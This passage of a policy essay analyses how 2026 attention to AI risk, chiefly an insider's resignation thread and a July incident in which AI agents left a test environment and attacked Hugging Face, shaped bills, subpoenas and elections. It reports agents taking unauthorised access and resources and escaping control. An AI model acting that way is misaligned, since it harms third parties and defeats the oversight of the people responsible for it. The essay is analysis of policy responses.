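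That goes further than the method allows. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores must balance out at zero, and some theme has to finish last even if all 18 messages are persuasive. The test also had no control group that saw no messages, so it can't show whether any of them changed anyone's mind. It does show that campaigners with room for one message would probably do better with jobs than with extinction, which was the practical question for researchers who want to mobilise the public.

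The same paper found that Google search interest in "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the famous open letters and summits on AI risk, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Participants in the paper's focus groups kept mentioning one of them, Adam Raine. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but a named victim seems to have led people to look up the policy, which counts against the idea that stories about people distract from risk.

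The Engagious sessions came closer to comparing warnings from famous people with an account of an incident. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack and was much more persuasive. It gave participants who had dismissed such dangers as scaremongering a real example. Several participants mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

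The two rounds differed in other ways, so the apparent advantage of incidents over personalities may have other causes. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an unpopular argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. News about AI had changed between the rounds, and participants were not randomly assigned to a script. A warning from a chief executive is an appeal to authority, so neither round tested a personality story such as Altman's quarrel with Musk.

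The two sets of results are reasonably consistent. In 2025, campaigners who warned about extinction had no real case of agents escaping a test and attacking another company, and their messages came last. With such a case, both conservatives and liberals found the same fear plausible. If the case made the difference, people trying to explain the risk lose a persuasive example whenever an incident goes unnoticed. It also means that the posts that get the most attention need not be the most persuasive, since Coxon's first message relied on his authority as an insider and described no incident.

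In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim, made by some critics of the AI safety movement, that talk of extinction draws concern away from problems such as biased software. In three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

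This is a reason not to assume that concern about one subject must fall when concern about another rises. By analogy, someone who reads about a feud may worry about rogue agents as much as before. But the complaint about social media is mainly about limited space in the feed. The experiments supplied every headline directly, so they can't show what happens when one item displaces another.

None of these experiments set a personality story against an incident report, though a fairly simple one could. Researchers would give everyone the same short report of an agent incident among other news. Half the participants, chosen at random, would also get three stories about feuds in the AI industry, and the rest would get three stories of similar length about sport. A week later, both groups would answer questions about the incident and rank AI among other issues. If 30% of the sport group could still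 say what the agent had done, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 25% in the feud group. A third group could get the feud stories without the incident report, as happens when a feed leaves the incident out. If the feud stories hardly affected memory but this third group ranked AI lower, the problem would be what the feed leaves out, much more than people's appetite for gossip.

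## How attention reaches lawmakers and officials

Few American voters rank AI among their main concerns, so if online attention changes policy, it probably does so mainly by routes other than elections. Officials use social media themselves, read the press, hear from constituents and deal with organised groups, and all four routes were heavily used in 2026.

The day after Coxon's thread, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, posted on X calling for a special session of Congress on AI. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members wanted urgent action that week. Luna's post is evidence that news of the warnings had reached her, but she might have heard it through her feed, a reporter or a worried colleague.

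Press coverage can prompt officials to act without a viral post. Mills (2026) writes in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that leading Democrats demanded new restrictions on 25 November after Axios reported on safety alarms inside the AI companies. Constituents often hear about a bill from campaigners. 5 Calls, which helps people phone Congress, built its page *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* around the July attack on Hugging Face. The page is evidence that campaigners expected the attack to motivate people to call, but not that it did.

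Organised groups can act quickly. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, two congressmen introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems, with supporting quotes from the leaders of four advocacy groups, including ControlAI, and an official of a fifth, the Future of Life Institute. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute are also among the groups that pay for videos about AI risk. Their opponents have also reached officials. Johnston noted that in September the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

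Surveys that ask lawmakers or their staff where they learn about AI are hard to find, so it's unclear which route matters most. One senior Democrat told Solender it would be "a waste" for the member's own staff to learn a lot about AI if a special committee could do it for them. An office like that relies heavily on what reporters, lobbyists and colleagues tell it.

### Who follows whom

The best general evidence on whether politicians follow public attention is *Who Leads? Who Follows?* (2019), by Pablo Barberá and colleagues. They collected tweets from 2013 and 2014 by members of Congress, news outlets and several samples of users, including supporters of each party. A program sorted the tweets into 100 topics, and the researchers then tested whose attention to a topic tended to move first. In simplified form:

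legislators' attention today = a + b × their own recent attention + c × the public's recent attention + d × the media's recent attention

If c is well above zero, public attention helps predict what legislators will tweet about next. A matching equation tests the reverse. Barberá's team found that legislators were more likely to follow the public than to lead it, even after allowing for the media, and that they followed their own supporters more closely than the general public.

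The tweets date from before Twitter ranked its feed, so legislators were already following public attention without ranking, though ranking may change which subjects they follow. The study's outcome measure is tweets, and a member can post about the subjects the public is discussing without doing anything else about them. The order of events doesn't prove influence either. If the public reacts to news within minutes and an office checks every post with three people, the office will seem to follow the public even when both are reacting to the same news.

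Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It describes "focusing events" as sudden, rare events that cause harm or suggest that worse is possible, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. Such events usually drew attention, but what followed depended heavily on who was ready to use it. Earthquake policy had a community of scientists and engineers with proposals ready, while hurricane policy had much less of one. When the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in 1989, Congress had been debating liability for spills for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

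In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland distinguishes attention from learning. By his test, there is good reason to think that lawmakers have learned from an event only if they change policy to address what it exposed. The test is useful in 2026 because anyone can compare a bill's text with the incident its sponsors cite.

The July attack fits Birkland's definition quite well. Coxon's thread fits less well because, although it was sudden, it revealed what some researchers believed rather than a new harm.

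### July to December 2026

| Date | Official act | Trigger that officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | The Hugging Face attack, and the June export controls on Anthropic's models |
| 3 August | Fifteen Republican state attorneys general write to OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack |
| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena to OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack |
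| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Frightening new stories about AI "nearly every day" |
| 9 to 11 September | Dozens of members of Congress call for action | The warnings from Coxon and his former colleagues |
| Week of 8 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation into OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack and other cases of models "going rogue" |
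| 14 September | President Trump calls fears of an AI takeover a hoax | The warnings, and AI companies' calls for regulation |
| 15 September | News breaks that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal want a vote on their AI testing bill | Agents hacking into public websites and systems |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack |
| 25 November | Leading Democrats demand restrictions | Press reports of alarm inside AI companies |
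| 30 November | Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, calls for humans always to keep control of AI | The prospect of AI improving itself without human direction |

For six of the eleven acts, officials cited the Hugging Face attack or similar break-ins. Only the calls of 9 to 11 September were mainly a response to the resignation, although it also contributed to the events behind Trump's posts. The list covers only prominent acts, and the resignation would account for a much larger share if every post by every member of Congress were included.

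### An off switch, and the accident it leaves out

The AI Kill Switch Act at first appears to be a direct response to an incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described it as released days after a model "went rogue". The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose computing cost more than $100 million. They would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

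But the footer of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. The attack can hardly have shaped a draft written before the public knew about it.

The bill's text also probably doesn't cover the attack, because it defines a "covered incident" as something that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a structured test. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* pointed out that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the exclusion probably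 still applies.

The bill deals much better with the second trigger its sponsors cited in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most powerful models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off until 1 July. Lieu complained in an op-ed that the government had improvised with a trade rule and had no "graduated options" between doing nothing and a complete shutdown. The bill provides these, from slowing service to shutting it down. By Birkland's test, then, Lieu seems to have learned from the export controls, which involved no rogue agent, and then used the attack to explain why the bill was urgent.

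The attack was still relevant because it gave the sponsors a reason to release the bill that week and a story that needed no explanation. In August, Lieu was still citing further agent hacks to argue for passing the bill within the year, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

A more technical account of the incidents reached policymakers on 6 August, two weeks after the bill. The Institute for Security and Technology rated the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins and the UK government's tests at Level 2 on a scale it had published in February, which runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental failure of control). An incident reaches Level 2 when it moves from test systems to real ones and several pieces of evidence point to the same kind of dangerous behaviour. In these cases, the behaviour was agents taking access and resources that nobody had authorised.

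The Institute also found that in every incident, people had turned off some of the safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some way onto the internet. The Kill Switch Act would not directly require companies to change any of these conditions. A company that isn't watching its agents might not know when to use its off switch, even if the switch works perfectly. The Institute also asked for clearer disclosure, including of the instructions the agents had received. The bill would require reports, but not about structured tests, and it would exempt companies' non-public information from freedom of information laws.

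This kind of reading is less exciting than a story about an escape, but more useful to someone drafting a rule. However, it depends on the companies' own accounts, and distinguishing Level 1 from Level 2 requires judgement.

### Subpoenas need fewer votes

State attorneys general moved faster than Congress and focused more closely on the incident itself. According to *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records* (Knowles, 2026), their letter of 3 August demanded that OpenAI preserve records, protect employees who report dangerous conduct and stop this kind of test until it could show that it could contain its models. The last demand directly concerns how the agents got out.

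Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, then issued a subpoena. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) described a possible breach of the state's consumer protection laws. Marshall called the attack an "AI lab leak" and said it had shown that people's worst fears were "not just theoretical".

There is a strong case that the attack led to Marshall's subpoena, since Marshall needed no new law and would have had nothing to subpoena without the attack. It's much less clear that social media contributed, because OpenAI's admission was already international news and a break-in at another company is an obvious subject for an attorney general to investigate.

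Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* linked the timing of Hawley's investigation to the concern that followed Coxon's resignation. But IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that the 16 questions he sent to Sam Altman were about the attack and OpenAI's response to it. If the *Examiner* is right, a personal story drew a senator's attention back to the incident seven weeks after OpenAI's admission.

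### What the resignation changed in Congress

In a report that BNN Bloomberg published as *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), Reuters judged the reaction to Coxon broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from AI company staff. It drew in lawmakers who seldom argue forcefully about AI. That may be the thread's clearest effect, and it fits what Barberá's team found, since posting is the easiest way for lawmakers to follow public attention.

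The members wanted very different things. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, asked for "prudent policymaking" and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". The senior Democrat who didn't want to spend staff time on AI said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of whoever makes them, so the claim that drew the views made the warning less persuasive to that Democrat.

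Trump responded on 14 September in six posts on his own platform, Truth Social. In one he wrote, "I am the Hoax Buster". He compared fears of an AI takeover to the investigations into his links with Russia and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He also attacked Amodei by name. Amodei had called for a slowdown two days earlier, and Altman and Musk had echoed him, so Trump was probably responding to them more than to Coxon.

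The sides in this dispute did not match the parties, though one might expect a personal story to cause party conflict. Hawley, Luna and Senator Ted Cruz, all Republicans, wanted Congress to act. The day after the posts, news came out that Hawley and Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their bill to set up a federal programme for testing AI systems. In their letter, which Solender (2026) quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they pointed to "rogue AI agent swarms" and argued that industry-led tests were not enough. So a week after the resignation, two senators cited the incidents to support a fairly technical measure.

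The broadest proposal of the year wasn't a response to Coxon either. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before the thread, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) covered it the same day. Sanders and Casar's summary proposes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development until a new regulator has rules in place. Their definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Existing models already match people at many tasks, so the ban might cover some of them, depending on how a court read "broad".

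Also on 3 September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using agents safely, Common Dreams reported. After the same summer of incidents, another pair of lawmakers wanted to outlaw a whole class of technology. A lawmaker's existing views seem to be a better guide to how broad a proposal will be than the kind of event that prompted it.

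Burnham's call in November is just as hard to classify. "Humans must keep control" is a very broad principle, and the worry he states, about AI that improves itself, is closer to Coxon's thread than to any break-in. But the agreement he wants to negotiate through the G20 group of large economies would also cover practical matters, namely independent checks and the disclosure of incidents.

How officials responded depended more on their office than on what prompted the response. Prosecutors and committee investigators asked for records about the July attack because their powers apply to particular events. Members of Congress and heads of government took positions on various subjects because they can comment on anything.

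### Bills that were waiting for a reason

Work on a Senate bill about catastrophic risks had begun before the thread. Cruz said that week that he was working on the bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, but Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) gave the thread too much credit when it wrote that the thread had done what a decade of hearings had not, by getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation.

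The same is true of other proposals that gained attention in September. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, almost a year before their letter. After the thread, Sanders wrote that he and Casar would "soon be introducing" their ban. Anyone who had missed the announcement a week earlier could have taken this as a reaction to Coxon. State legislators Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech had written AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, before they publicly asked the companies for a safety pact after the July attack.

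Officials who already want a law have good reason to cite the most vivid event available. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, describes how advocates keep solutions ready and wait for a problem to attach them to. The event an official cites is therefore good evidence of what the official thinks will persuade other people, but weaker evidence of what persuaded the official.

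Attention could still have had an effect despite the earlier preparation. The arguments over oil spill liability were also old when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, but it took the spill to get a law passed. Attention may affect a bill's chances of passing much more than its text. By that measure, the thread had achieved little before the election. The House had only four working days left when Solender wrote on 11 September, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that it would take no action on AI before a six-week recess.

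Researchers could test the influence of the thread and the attack more directly by repeating Barberá's method on posts from July to December. If lawmakers' posts about AI rose after 8 September mainly among those whose supporters were already sharing the thread, the feed would be a plausible cause. If they rose equally among all members, press coverage would be a more likely cause. Successive drafts would be the best evidence of influence on bills. If the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act removed the exclusion for structured testing, the July attack could explain the change.

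### Did AI move votes in November?

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November, and candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI. The candidates talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Coxon's thread and the METR report on the Hugging Face attack were about other subjects, so even a voter who chose a candidate because of AI may not have been thinking about loss of control.

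Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures, which fits the October polls on voters' priorities. It also reported that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. This is weak evidence that voters preferred the safety side's message. A group's record depends on which races it enters, and any group that mostly backed Democrats would have looked effective in a year when Democrats did so well. A better test would compare similar districts with and without heavy spending on AI, or ask people straight after they voted what they knew about the candidates' positions.

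The election may still have more effect on AI policy than AI had on the race. In September, many Democrats were already calling AI an issue to tackle in 2027 if they won, and from January they will decide which bills get hearings and votes. Any bill would still need either the signature of the president, who has called the danger a hoax, or enough votes to override his veto.
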